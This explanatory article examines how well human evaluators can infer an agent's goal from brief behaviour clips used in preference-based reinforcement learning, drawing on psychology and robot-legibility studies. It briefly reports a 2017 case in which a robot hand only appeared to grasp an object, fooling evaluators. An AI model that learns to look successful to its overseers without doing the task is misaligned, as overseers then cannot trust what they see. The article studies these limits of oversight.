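# What evaluators can and cannot infer about an agent's goal from brief behaviour clips

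## Agents, clips and preference labels

Some AI agents learn from people who compare short clips of the agents' behaviour. In a typical session, an evaluator sees two clips of a simulated one-legged robot, each one or two seconds long. The robot lurches to the right and stays upright in the left clip, and falls backwards in the right clip. The evaluator picks the left clip and continues through several hundred pairs, spending three to five seconds on each. By the end, the robot hops steadily to the right, although nobody gave the training system a formula for hopping.

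An *agent* is a system that chooses actions step by step, such as a robot, a game player or a language model that uses tools. The *evaluator* is the person or other AI model that watches and judges the agent's behaviour. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run of the agent, and a *clip* is a continuous piece of it (technical papers write "segment"). A *preference label* records which of two clips the evaluator judged better. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the consequences of behaviour count. It is often far longer than a clip, which causes much of the trouble with clip labels.

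### How the training works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind gave the procedure its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their system runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. The second cuts clips from the agent's trajectories and sends pairs of them to an evaluator to compare. The third fits a *reward model*, a function that scores each step, so that its scores agree as well as possible with the evaluator's labels so far. The agent's reward comes from these scores, so when the reward model changes, the agent's behaviour changes too, which supplies new clips to compare.

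Evaluators could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The system counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded "can't tell" answers. The agent began by acting at random, and a quarter of all comparisons in the robot tasks came from that stage.

Collecting labels throughout training mattered. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start, the agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The early clips came from a different range of situations than the ones the agent later reached, so the reward model had captured only part of what mattered in the game.

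With 700 human labels per task, the method nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels per game, most agents improved a good deal, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level. In the best-known result, the one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background. The researchers also spent two hours writing their own reward formula, which produced a less elegant backflip.

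Both people and AI models now do this kind of judging. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person compared clips of a real robot arm and supplied just ten labels for opening a drawer. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) keeps the 2017 loop but takes its labels from a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses such a model to rank robot controllers from pairs of videos. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes much the same procedure for language models, with pairs of written answers in place of clips.

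### The arithmetic of a label

To fit a reward model, the system needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The sum of rewards over a whole trajectory is the *return*, and the sum inside one clip is the *partial return*. Christiano and colleagues assumed that evaluators tend to prefer the clip with the higher partial return. (A later alternative uses regret, the return that the actions gave up compared with the best possible ones.) They turned the tendency into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons and a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess:

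P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the partial returns of the two clips. If they are 3 and 2, then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) is about 7.4. Dividing 20.1 by the sum of the two, 27.5, gives 0.73, so the evaluator should pick the first clip about 73% of the time.

Fitting works from the evaluator's choices back to the rewards. If the evaluator picked the first clip, the reward model's penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the evaluator picked the second, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The system adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty over all the labels. Because people make some mistakes even on easy pairs, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the evaluator answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps the probability at 0.95, however large the difference in predicted reward between the clips.

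Only the difference between the partial returns matters in this formula. Values of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, so a label is evidence of which clip has the higher partial return, but not of whether either clip is good. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods for scoring robot behaviour, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore treat scores learned this way as meaningful only for ranking items like those in the training comparisons.

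The formula also constrains only sums of rewards, not the rewards at single steps. A five-step clip with a partial return of 3 may have earned all 3 on its last step or 0.6 on each, and the label is the same either way. Yet most training methods then use the reward model one step at a time. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that the agent's updates can therefore depend on an arbitrary split of the return across steps. Labels on other, overlapping clips can narrow the possible splits, though not necessarily to one.

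### Two goals and a judgement of quality

The goal the agent pursues, the quality of the behaviour in the clip, and the goal the evaluator wants pursued are distinct, though easily confused. The Atari driving game Enduro illustrates the difference, because Christiano and colleagues used it for two tasks. In one, evaluators had to favour clips in which the agent passed other cars. In the other, the agent had to stay level with the traffic, and passing counted against it.

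When a clip shows the car passing two others, the agent may be trying to overtake, to go fast, or to do something else that looks the same for two seconds. Early in training it may have no goal at all, because it is acting at random. Evaluators judge the driving by their own goal, so the same clip is good under the first set of instructions and bad under the second. The label records how the clips compare by that standard, but not the evaluator's goal or the agent's.

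Preference labels can also be made without a human evaluator. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model for robots on over a million trajectories and used rules to build the comparisons. For example, an expert demonstration ranks above a failed attempt at the same instruction, and a video played forwards ranks above one that runs partly in reverse. These rules take the place of the evaluator's goal, which somebody has to work out when there is a real evaluator.

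### What the evaluator infers about the agent

How much an evaluator has to infer depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues tried to minimise inference by telling their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". For the one-legged robot, the criterion was how far the robot's centre moved to the right, which is almost a measurement. But contractors for the Atari tasks had to play each game for five minutes first, because short clips often leave it unclear what a game is about. When an action matters mainly for what it leads to, as when a robot arm reaches towards a crowded table, the evaluator cannot judge it without some idea of what the arm is reaching for.

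The standard account of this inference comes from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. An observer assumes that agents mostly take efficient routes to their goals, and reasons back from the route to the goal with Bayes' rule. For two candidate goals, say a cup and a plate on that table, the rule reads:

P(cup | actions) / P(plate | actions) = [P(cup) / P(plate)] × [P(actions | cup) / P(actions | plate)]

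The left side is the posterior odds, the observer's relative confidence in the two goals after watching. It equals the prior odds times the ratio of how likely the observed actions are under each goal.

Suppose the evaluator initially considers the cup and the plate equally likely to be the arm's goal. The arm then swings left, a movement with probability 0.6 if the goal is the cup and 0.2 if it is the plate. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 for the cup, a probability of 0.75. A second movement with the same ratio would bring the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. Movements like these, which shift the odds, are *diagnostic steps*. A movement that is equally likely under both goals leaves the odds unchanged, however long it lasts. The evaluator's conclusion also depends on the prior. An evaluator who started at 4 to 1 for the plate would still favour the plate after the first swing,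 at 4 to 3.

The likelihoods come from a model of the agent. Baker and colleagues gave each action a probability that rises exponentially with its expected value for the goal, and a parameter β sets how reliably the agent takes the best action. A detour is strong evidence against a goal when β is high, but when β is low the observer can attribute it to error. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses the same scheme for short animations and updates the probabilities after every action.

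Baker and colleagues tested the account on 16 people, who watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. While the dot was going round a wall, on an efficient path to both goal A and goal B, people gave the two similar probabilities. Once it had passed the wall and turned towards one of them, people favoured that goal. When the wall had a gap, people rated B less likely while the dot was still going round, since an agent heading for B would have taken the shortcut.

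A clip that stopped before the turn would therefore have left a careful viewer undecided. Viewers in the experiment also knew that each dot was heading for a goal, and they could see the possible goals marked on the screen and a trace of the whole path so far. Someone judging a two-second clip from the middle of a run may have none of this information.

### What the training system infers about the evaluator

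The training system faces a similar problem. It cannot observe what the evaluator wants, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes, and has to approximate it from the labels. The evaluator infers a goal from an agent's actions by assuming that agents mostly choose what serves their goals. In the same way, the training system infers a reward model from the labels by assuming that evaluators mostly choose the clip with the higher partial return, and both assumptions have the same exponential form.

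An evaluator labels a clip according to what they believe happened, but the training system applies the label to what actually happened. Lang and Forré (2025) model this difference in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In their model, a person values certain features of behaviour and scores a clip by adding up those values, each weighted by how strongly the person believes the feature is present. Suppose an evaluator values each overtaken car at 1 and a crash at −3, and a clip contains two overtakings and a crash just outside the picture. The evaluator scores the clip at 2, although the true figure is −1, and the fitting procedure assigns the 2 to behaviour that includes the crash. OpenAI and DeepMind encountered a real case in 2017, when a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

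Lang and Forré propose to assign the feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believed had occurred. That would fix the example, but it requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs, and they accept that nobody can specify one precisely. Their paper is theoretical and offers looser conditions under which an imperfect model would still be enough.

In one experiment, evaluators' beliefs about an agent affected their preference labels. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, drawn from the same set for everyone. One clip in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well and another watched it drift across lanes and crash. The group that saw the crashes leaned more towards the cautious clips (46 people per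 group, p = 0.015). The effect was small, and a group that saw no introductory video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The beliefs concerned the car's competence rather than its goal, so this is indirect evidence about goal inference.

Dandekar and colleagues then simulated how such beliefs affect the trained agent, using a small grid world with a cliff. They generated labels from an artificial evaluator with a fixed belief about how often the agent acts at random. When the agent never acted at random and the evaluator knew this, the trained agent earned an average return of 7.92. When the evaluator wrongly believed that the agent acted at random 30% of the time, the return fell to 1.71. But accurate beliefs did not always lead to higher returns. When the agent really did act at random 10% of the time, labels from an evaluator who believed it never did led to a return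 of 3.11, compared with only 1.47 for labels based on the correct figure.

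## How people read intentions from movement

People readily attribute goals to moving things and often agree on what those goals are. Checking whether they are right is harder. The classic experiments used moving drawings, which have no goals, so psychologists could measure only what viewers concluded and how much they agreed.

### Triangles that fight

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Thirty-four students watched it twice and were asked to "write down what happened in the picture". Only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms, and even that student called the large triangle "he" in the last sentence. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people and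 in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, such as one in which two men fight over a woman, who escapes with the weaker man while the other smashes up the room.

A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people and answered questions about them. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or something close to it, and 33 thought the disc entered the house for protection. The questions contributed to this agreement, since one was why the two triangles fought. But all the students in the first group, except the one who gave a geometrical description, had also reported a fight unprompted.

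Heider and Simmel traced some of these readings to timing and contact. When the large triangle rushes up to the small one and stops, and the small one then moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. Other movements are ambiguous on their own. When two figures move in single file, the one behind could be chasing the one in front or following its lead. Students thought the large triangle was chasing the other two shapes because they had already seen it beat one of them in a fight. A third group watched the film backwards, and their stories varied much more. Of the nine who gave a clear account of the single-file scene, four said the small shapes were chasing the large triangle and five said the large triangle was leading them.

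The motives students saw depended even more on context. The disc's move into the house looked like hiding because there was a fight outside. When the large triangle went in after it, students saw a pursuit, probably because the next scene showed the triangle cornering the disc. Heider and Simmel concluded, "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves". Viewers who saw a clip of the entry alone, without the surrounding scenes, would probably still find a motive in it, but they would agree less about which one.

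### Efficiency as the clue

The psychologists Gergely and Csibra proposed that observers infer goals from movement by taking a *teleological stance*. Observers treat an end state as the goal of a movement if the movement is an efficient way to reach it, given the obstacles. Csibra (2003) explains in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that the stance relates a behaviour, its physical surroundings and an end state. For example, an observer who sees someone pull the cork from a full bottle can infer that the goal is to get at the wine, because pulling the cork would otherwise be pointless. The observer need not attribute any thoughts to the agent, whereas in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's better-known "intentional stance", the observer also attributes beliefs and desires.

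The main evidence comes from infants, who have little experience of other people's plans. In the original experiment, reported in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995), infants repeatedly watched an animated ball jump over a barrier to reach a second ball. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed the ball either making the same jump or going straight to the second ball. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump, which no longer served a purpose. If they had learned only the movement, the straight path should have surprised them more, because they had never seen it. Other infants had first seen the jump with the barrier behind the ball, where jumping was pointless from the start, and they showed no such difference in looking time. Later work extended the experiment to nine-month-olds.

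Infants can also infer a goal they never see achieved. Csibra describes an animation in which a large ball follows a small one. The small ball slips through a narrow gap, the large one has to go around, and the film ends before the large ball catches the small one. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour than if it went through. An evaluator faces much the same task when a clip ends before the agent has finished.

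One-year-olds apparently expect agents to avoid risk as well as wasted effort. In *Dangerous Ground*, a more recent preregistered replication, infants watched an agent choose which of two trenches to jump. They looked for about 22 seconds when it chose the deeper trench and 18 seconds when it chose the shallower one, although its movements were identical.

Looking time is an indirect measure, because psychologists have to interpret a longer look as surprise. The rule also requires that the agent be reasonably competent and that the observer can see the obstacles, and clips of AI agents often don't meet these requirements. A half-trained robot may jump when there is no obstacle because it has not yet learned to walk, and an evaluator who applies the rule will look for a purpose that does not exist. A competent robot may swerve around a box that lies outside the picture, and the evaluator must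 then either guess that there is a hidden obstacle or conclude that the robot's goal is off to the side.

### Testing the account in mazes

The teleological stance explains which of two movements an infant finds odd, but it gives no probabilities. Baker and colleagues supplied these in the maze experiments for their inverse-planning account. Their models assign a cost of 1 to a straight step, √2 to a diagonal one and 1 to standing still, until the agent reaches its goal. The lower a route's cost for a given goal, the more strongly it suggests that goal. Work on robot motion uses a similar cost-based formula.

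Participants heard that the dots were intelligent aliens, each moving towards a different goal. They saw 99 different animations, which stopped after anything from 3 to 16 steps. Baker and colleagues compared the participants' ratings with four models of what an observer might assume:

- The agent has one goal and keeps it, so any odd movement is an error.
- The agent has one goal at a time but may change it after any step.
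- The agent may visit a subgoal on the way to its final goal.
- The agent is probably heading for whatever it moved towards in its latest step. This is a simple rule of thumb that ignores the rest of the path.

Observers who make different assumptions about whether a goal can change can draw different conclusions from the same movement. Suppose an agent's goal is either A or B. Its path so far favours A by 9 to 1, but its next step is three times as likely if the goal is B. An observer who assumes a fixed goal combines the two and still favours A by 9 to 3, a probability of 0.75. A second observer thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent picked its goal again just before the step, with A and B equally likely. For this observer, the probability of A before the step falls from 0.9 to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The step then reduces the odds to 4 to 3, a probability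 of 0.57. An observer who uses only the latest step favours B by 3 to 1.

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments with different tasks. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Goal at the moment the animation stops | Goal at an earlier point, judged in hindsight | Route from a new starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
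| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, people were usually unsure of the goal at the start of a path and grew more confident as they saw more of it. But when the dot went past the gap in the wall that led to B, people at first favoured A. If the dot then turned towards B, they switched to B almost at once. The changing-goals model reproduced this switch, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A because all the earlier steps counted against B.

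The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model overall, because in most animations the latest step points the same way as the rest of the path. It failed at stopping points where the last few steps fitted A and B equally well but the earlier route had indicated A. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B there, whereas the rule gave the two about the same probability. An evaluator whose clip begins after the informative part of the route sees only the ambiguous steps.

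In the second experiment, 16 new participants watched a whole path and then judged which goal the alien had "had in mind" at an earlier, marked point. Their ratings were generally less decisive than those of people who had seen the path only up to that point, and they did not assume that the alien had wanted its final destination all along. The two models without goal changes did badly because their output is the same for every point on a path. Similarly, an evaluator labelling a clip may see the agent arrive somewhere and still not believe that it was heading there when the clip began.

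In the third experiment, which was about subgoals, 23 people saw an alien's complete paths to a goal and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. People suspected a subgoal when the alien took a detour, and more strongly when the detour was larger or when paths from several starting points bent through the same spot. Baker and colleagues compare this to a person walking home from work. One small deviation could be chance, but a regular detour of a few blocks at the same place suggests a stop at a shop. A single short clip can show a detour but not whether the agent takes it regularly.

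No single model best matched people's judgements in all three experiments. In each, the best match was also the model that best explained the set of animations people had watched. Baker and colleagues suggest that viewers use the examples they see to work out what kinds of goals to expect. If so, an evaluator's reading of a clip may depend partly on which clips they saw before it.

### What a reaching hand gives away

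A dot in a maze has only a path, but a human arm also has a speed, a grip and a wrist height. These can differ with the person's purpose even when the object and the setting are the same. In an early experiment described in *The visible face of intention*, people grasped a disc and then either threw it or fitted it carefully into place. They slowed down for longer before the grasp when they were going to fit it.

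In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) tested whether observers can use differences in movement to tell what someone intends. They recorded 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink or to pour from it, and tracked 16 features of each movement. A statistical classifier using all 16 features identified the intention correctly for 92.3% of the reaches, so the movements did contain information about intention.

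Human viewers did far worse. They watched videos that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, chose "drink" or "pour", and rated their confidence. Cavallo and colleagues scored them on a scale that combines answers with confidence, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.608 on the 100 most typical reaches. A new group saw a larger set of 256 reaches that included those 100 and scored 0.531, which was not reliably better than guessing. This group answered correctly 51.9% of the time.

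The researchers then built a model of the cues that viewers relied on. For example, viewers tended to answer "pour" if the wrist was less than about 14 centimetres above the table late in the reach. They used the model to search a batch of reaches that nobody had judged and pick the 100 that should be easiest to read. A third group of viewers got 67.7% of these right. *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* reports somewhat higher figures for the same choice, 74% for drinking and 73% for pouring.

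If drinking and pouring are equally common and observers err equally often on both, the odds that an answer is correct are about 12 to 1 for the classifier (92.3 divided by 7.7), 2.1 to 1 for a viewer of the easiest reaches, and 1.08 to 1, barely better than even, for a viewer of the fuller set. Cavallo and colleagues describe their results as conclusive evidence that observers use the information in a movement. That is fair for the selected reaches, but an evaluator who watches whatever an agent happens to do is in a situation closer to that of someone viewing the fuller set.

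Other experiments support the more pessimistic reading. Cavallo and colleagues cite earlier work in which viewers could not tell from the reach alone whether someone was going to eat an object or put it down. *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius, 2021) used more natural scenes. Its 64 videos show a person across a table reaching for a cup, either to drink from it or to move it. Viewers could see the whole upper body, but a hat hid the eyes. The reaches lasted 1.1 seconds on average, about as long as the shortest clips in the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues.

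In a first experiment with 30 people, the median score was 50.8%, and the evidence that viewers did better than chance was very weak. In a preregistered follow-up with 50 people, the average was 46.9%, slightly worse than guessing. The data were about 25 times more likely if viewers could not beat chance than if they could. Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure the movements, so they could not tell whether viewers had missed the relevant cues or whether these reaches contained none.

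The most recent of these experiments had a similar result. Arcuri, Ardizzi and Gallese (2025), in *Reading out bodily cues to predict interactions*, asked 40 people whether a hand reaching for a wooden block was going to pass it to somebody or place it on a stand. The clips lasted about 0.6 seconds and showed only the arm. On the same scale as before, the average score was 0.54, which is slightly better than guessing. Scores varied widely. Half of the viewers scored above 0.55, but seven scored below 0.45, so they tended to mistake passing for placing. The people in the videos moved more slowly when they were going to pass the block, but these seven viewers took fast, wide movements as the sign of passing. Because 0.45 is close to 0.5, a few of the seven may have been guessing.

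*Doing It Your Way* reports that some people's reaching styles reveal their intentions less clearly than others do. All these experiments used human arms, which viewers have watched all their lives. A robot arm may have no habits that distinguish reaches for different purposes, or its habits may mean something different from similar human ones.

### Thin slices of behaviour

Separate research seems much more encouraging about short clips. Ambady and Rosenthal (1992), in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, combined 38 results on how well people predict outcomes in social and clinical psychology from less than five minutes of someone's behaviour. The average correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.39, roughly equivalent to being right 70% of the time when choosing between two equally likely outcomes. Predictions from less than half a minute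 of behaviour were not significantly worse than predictions from four or five minutes.

Half a minute may be enough to judge a trait such as warmth but not to identify an agent's goal. Warmth is present throughout a conversation, so one slice is about as good a sample of it as another. Evidence about a goal tends to be concentrated in a few steps, such as the dot's turn once it had passed the wall, so a short clip can miss it.

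The two kinds of judgement also have different standards of success. A correlation of 0.39 means that judges ranked people roughly correctly, for instance from the least to the most effective teacher. An evaluator deciding whether a robot arm is reaching for the cup or the plate needs the right answer for that one arm. Thin-slice judgements also rely on expressive behaviour, such as faces, gestures and tones of voice, which people use to communicate with one another. Most artificial agents have nothing comparable. Even with human agents, the face may contribute little to judgements about goals. When Arcuri and colleagues repeated their experiment with the whole person in view, the new viewers looked at the face far more than at the hand or arm, but their average score was again 0.54.

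### Agreement, confidence and correctness

The high correlations in the maze experiments measure how closely a model matches people's ratings, not whether those ratings are accurate. People can be wrong in just the way the model predicts. Baker and colleagues drew each path with a destination in mind. One path led to goal A through the gap in the wall, although the gap was on the shortest route to B and was a slower way to A. Before the dot turned, people rated B the most likely goal and A about half as likely, and the changing-goals model closely followed their ratings. This match contributed to the high correlation even though the viewers, who had reasoned well from what they could see, favoured the wrong goal.

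Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of their film produced which interpretations, and said they were not concerned with whether those interpretations were correct. Almost everyone in their second group agreed that the large triangle was a bully, but the triangle was a piece of cardboard, so nothing about it could have made that judgement correct.

Viewers' confidence is not a reliable guide to their accuracy either. In Arcuri and colleagues' first experiment, viewers who could see only the arm were no more accurate when they felt sure. In the second, where the face was visible, confidence was somewhat informative, with accuracy of 51.4% at the lowest of four confidence levels and 61.7% at the highest.

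Shared errors in preference labels are harder to deal with than scattered ones. A majority vote among ten evaluators will remove most of their independent slips. But if all ten watch the dot head for the gap and wrongly infer that it wants B, their labels will agree, and no one will be able to spot the mistake from the labels alone. Cavallo and colleagues could detect such errors because they knew why each person had reached for the bottle. The designers of a training system usually have no such record of what a half-trained agent is trying to do, and it may not be trying to do anything.

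## Legible and predictable motion

Roboticists can check viewers' guesses about a robot's goal because they set the goal themselves. They can also change how the robot moves and see whether the guesses improve. Their work separates two easily confused qualities, moving as people expect and moving so that people can tell where the robot is going.

### Opposite inferences

Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer would infer from knowing the goal. It is *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the motion early and correctly. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that the two properties are "fundamentally different and often contradictory", whereas roboticists had often assumed that predictable motion would also be legible.

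Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference between legible and predictable motion to handwriting. People write a diary quickly and from habit, so a friend who opened it would expect a scrawl. Neat letters would be easier to read but more surprising. Similarly, when a robot arm reaches for one of two neighbouring objects, people expect a direct reach, but for much of the way the hand could be going to either object. If the hand swings out to the side, away from the other object, people can identify the target sooner, although someone who already knew the target would not expect the swing.

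Dragan and Srinivasa give every path a cost, such as its length. In line with the teleological stance, they assume that observers expect efficient paths, so they score a path's predictability as exp(−cost), which falls as the cost rises.

For legibility they apply Bayes' rule, much as Baker and colleagues did for the dots in the mazes. The likelihood of a partial path, given a goal, is the share of all routes to that goal that begin with it, where cheap routes count exponentially more than costly ones. Adding up every route is impractical, so the model keeps only the cheapest ones:

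P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−(cost so far + cheapest completion)) / exp(−cheapest route from the start)

Dividing each goal's result by the total for all goals gives probabilities that add up to 1. A goal becomes less probable as the path so far wastes more effort for an agent heading there.

### A two-goal example

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) and is heading for (3, 4), on the right. The observer knows only that the goal is either there or at (−3, 4), on the left, and considers the two equally likely. Both goals are 5 units from the start, and the cost of a path is its length. The table compares two possible first steps, each 1 unit long.

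| | Straight towards the right-hand goal, to (0.6, 0.8) | Sideways, to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left to the right-hand goal | 4.00 | 4.47 |
| Distance left to the left-hand goal | 4.82 | 5.66 |
| Detour if the goal is on the right | 0 | 0.47 |
| Detour if the goal is on the left | 0.82 | 1.66 |
| Probability of the right-hand goal | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The detour is the total distance minus the 5 units of the shortest route. For the sideways step and the left-hand goal, it is 1 + 5.66 − 5 = 1.66. The odds for the right-hand goal are the exponential of the difference between the two goals' detours. They are exp(0.82), or about 2.3 to 1, after the straight step and exp(1.18), or about 3.3 to 1, after the sideways one.

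The straight step is a perfect start towards the right-hand goal, but also a fairly sensible start towards the left-hand one. The sideways step is slightly wasteful if the agent is heading for the right-hand goal and very wasteful if it is heading for the left-hand one. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) note that a path can become more legible by fitting the true goal better or by fitting the others worse.

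An observer who knew the goal would still expect the straight path. The whole path is 5 units long if the agent goes straight and 5.47 if it starts sideways, so the straight path is exp(0.47), or about 1.6, times as probable.

To score a whole path for legibility, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal over the path and give early moments more weight. A typical weight is the time remaining, T − t, where T is the total duration:

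legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

At a steady speed, with the probability taken at the start and after each unit of distance, the straight path scores about 0.72 and the path that starts sideways scores about 0.75. The sideways start helps only early on, and after 3 units the probability is slightly higher for the straight path (0.96) than for the other (0.95).

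The benefit of exaggeration also depends on the scene. When goals are close together, the agent has to swing wider. Efficient motion is already legible if it would make no sense for any other goal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives the example of a corridor, where the direct way to one end leads away from the other. Near an obstacle, the most legible path can pass closer to it than people expect, so an evaluator might mistake this legible motion for carelessness.

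The same idea applies to agents that do not move through space. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) covers plans made of separate actions, where an early action can show which goal the plan serves.

### Tests with viewers

The 2013 experiment, which Dragan and Srinivasa describe in full in their later article, used videos of a moving dot, a human arm and a two-armed robot called HERB. Each reached for one of two neighbouring objects, along a path that scored higher on either predictability or legibility. The researchers recruited 432 people online and gave each person one of two tasks. Some knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well each video matched it. Others watched a single video and stopped it as soon as they knew the goal.

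On average, people rated the predictable paths 0.8 points closer to what they had expected than the legible ones. Wrong guesses about the goal scored zero, and correct guesses scored higher the earlier they came. Legible paths averaged 6.75 on this measure and predictable paths 5.73, while random guessing would average 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

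HERB was an exception, because people found its legible path at least as predictable as the direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object on the way. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to push against the other object for support. Evaluators may similarly disagree about what efficient behaviour would look like for a half-trained agent with an unusual body.

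In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had a computer search for the most legible path and found that the path could become exaggerated without limit. This happens because the penalty for the path so far is the same whichever goal the agent has, so it cancels out of the probabilities. If the agent in the example went 10 units sideways, it would be 8.1 units from the right-hand goal, further than at the start, but the formula would still give that goal a probability above 0.99. A person would more likely conclude that the agent was going somewhere else.

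To prevent this, the researchers capped the cost of a path and called the permitted range a "trust region". They tested seven versions of the dot's path on 297 people, who again stopped the video when they felt sure of the goal. Scores rose until the cap reached 40 on the study's cost scale, then levelled off. At the highest cap, 320, people tended to answer either almost at once or only at the end, which suggested that the middle of the path confused them.

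A follow-up with 90 people tested this by showing everyone the first half of a path. Viewers were more confident, and more often right, with a cap of 40 than with no exaggeration or a cap of 320. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were also more inclined to believe that the dot was going to neither goal. The model cannot represent that belief, because it divides all the probability between the listed goals.

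### Working beside the robot

Viewers of a video only have to guess the robot's goal. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) instead asked 18 people to fill tea orders with a real robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup and the person gathered the matching ingredients, so people could start sooner if they could tell which cup the robot was reaching for. Each person worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which avoids collisions but may twist and turn. The researchers chose functional paths that were especially hard to read.

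When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. Total task time did not differ significantly, partly because some people looked back at the robot to check their guess. When the cups were far apart, legible motion gave no advantage on either measure.

People tended to rate the legible motion as both clearer and closer to what they expected, although Dragan and colleagues had expected the predictable motion to rate higher on the second measure. Some people called the legible motion "direct" or "efficient", and some described the predictable motion as inefficient or mistakenly said it first went towards the wrong cup. The researchers suggest that people mistook motion that was easy to work with for motion they would have expected.

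To check, they showed videos of both types to 16 other people who did not have to infer a goal. These viewers chose the predictable motion as closer to what they had expected about 70% of the time. Whether a path looks efficient may therefore depend on whether the viewer needs to work out where it leads.

People readily see purpose in awkward behaviour. After watching the functional motion, some participants thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, and one said it had "tricked me", but the planner had just produced a roundabout path. An evaluator who sees a half-trained agent wander could make the same mistake and reward it for exploring or penalise it for deceit.

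### How this affects clip labels

Suppose an evaluator wants the agent in the two-goal example to reach the right-hand goal, and compares clips of the two first steps. If the evaluator knows the agent is heading there, the straight step looks better because it brings the agent 1 unit closer, compared with 0.53 for the sideways step.

An evaluator who does not know the goal also has to consider the chance that the agent is going to the wrong place. By the formula, this chance is 31% after the straight step and 23% after the sideways one. Suppose the evaluator values arrival at the right-hand goal at 1 and at the left-hand goal at 0, and deducts a penalty for each unit by which a path to the right-hand goal exceeds the shortest route. The sideways clip is then better only if the penalty is below about 0.15 per unit. With a higher penalty, the evaluator rates the sideways clip lower, even though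 it shows the agent's goal more clearly.

If the labels mostly favour the direct path, training will push the agent towards direct paths, which may leave evaluators less sure of its goal in later clips. If evaluators instead reward clarity, the agent may learn to exaggerate its movements even where nobody needs the signal. Either outcome can occur even when evaluators answer honestly, because a label can mix judgements about the quality of the motion with judgements about the agent's goal.

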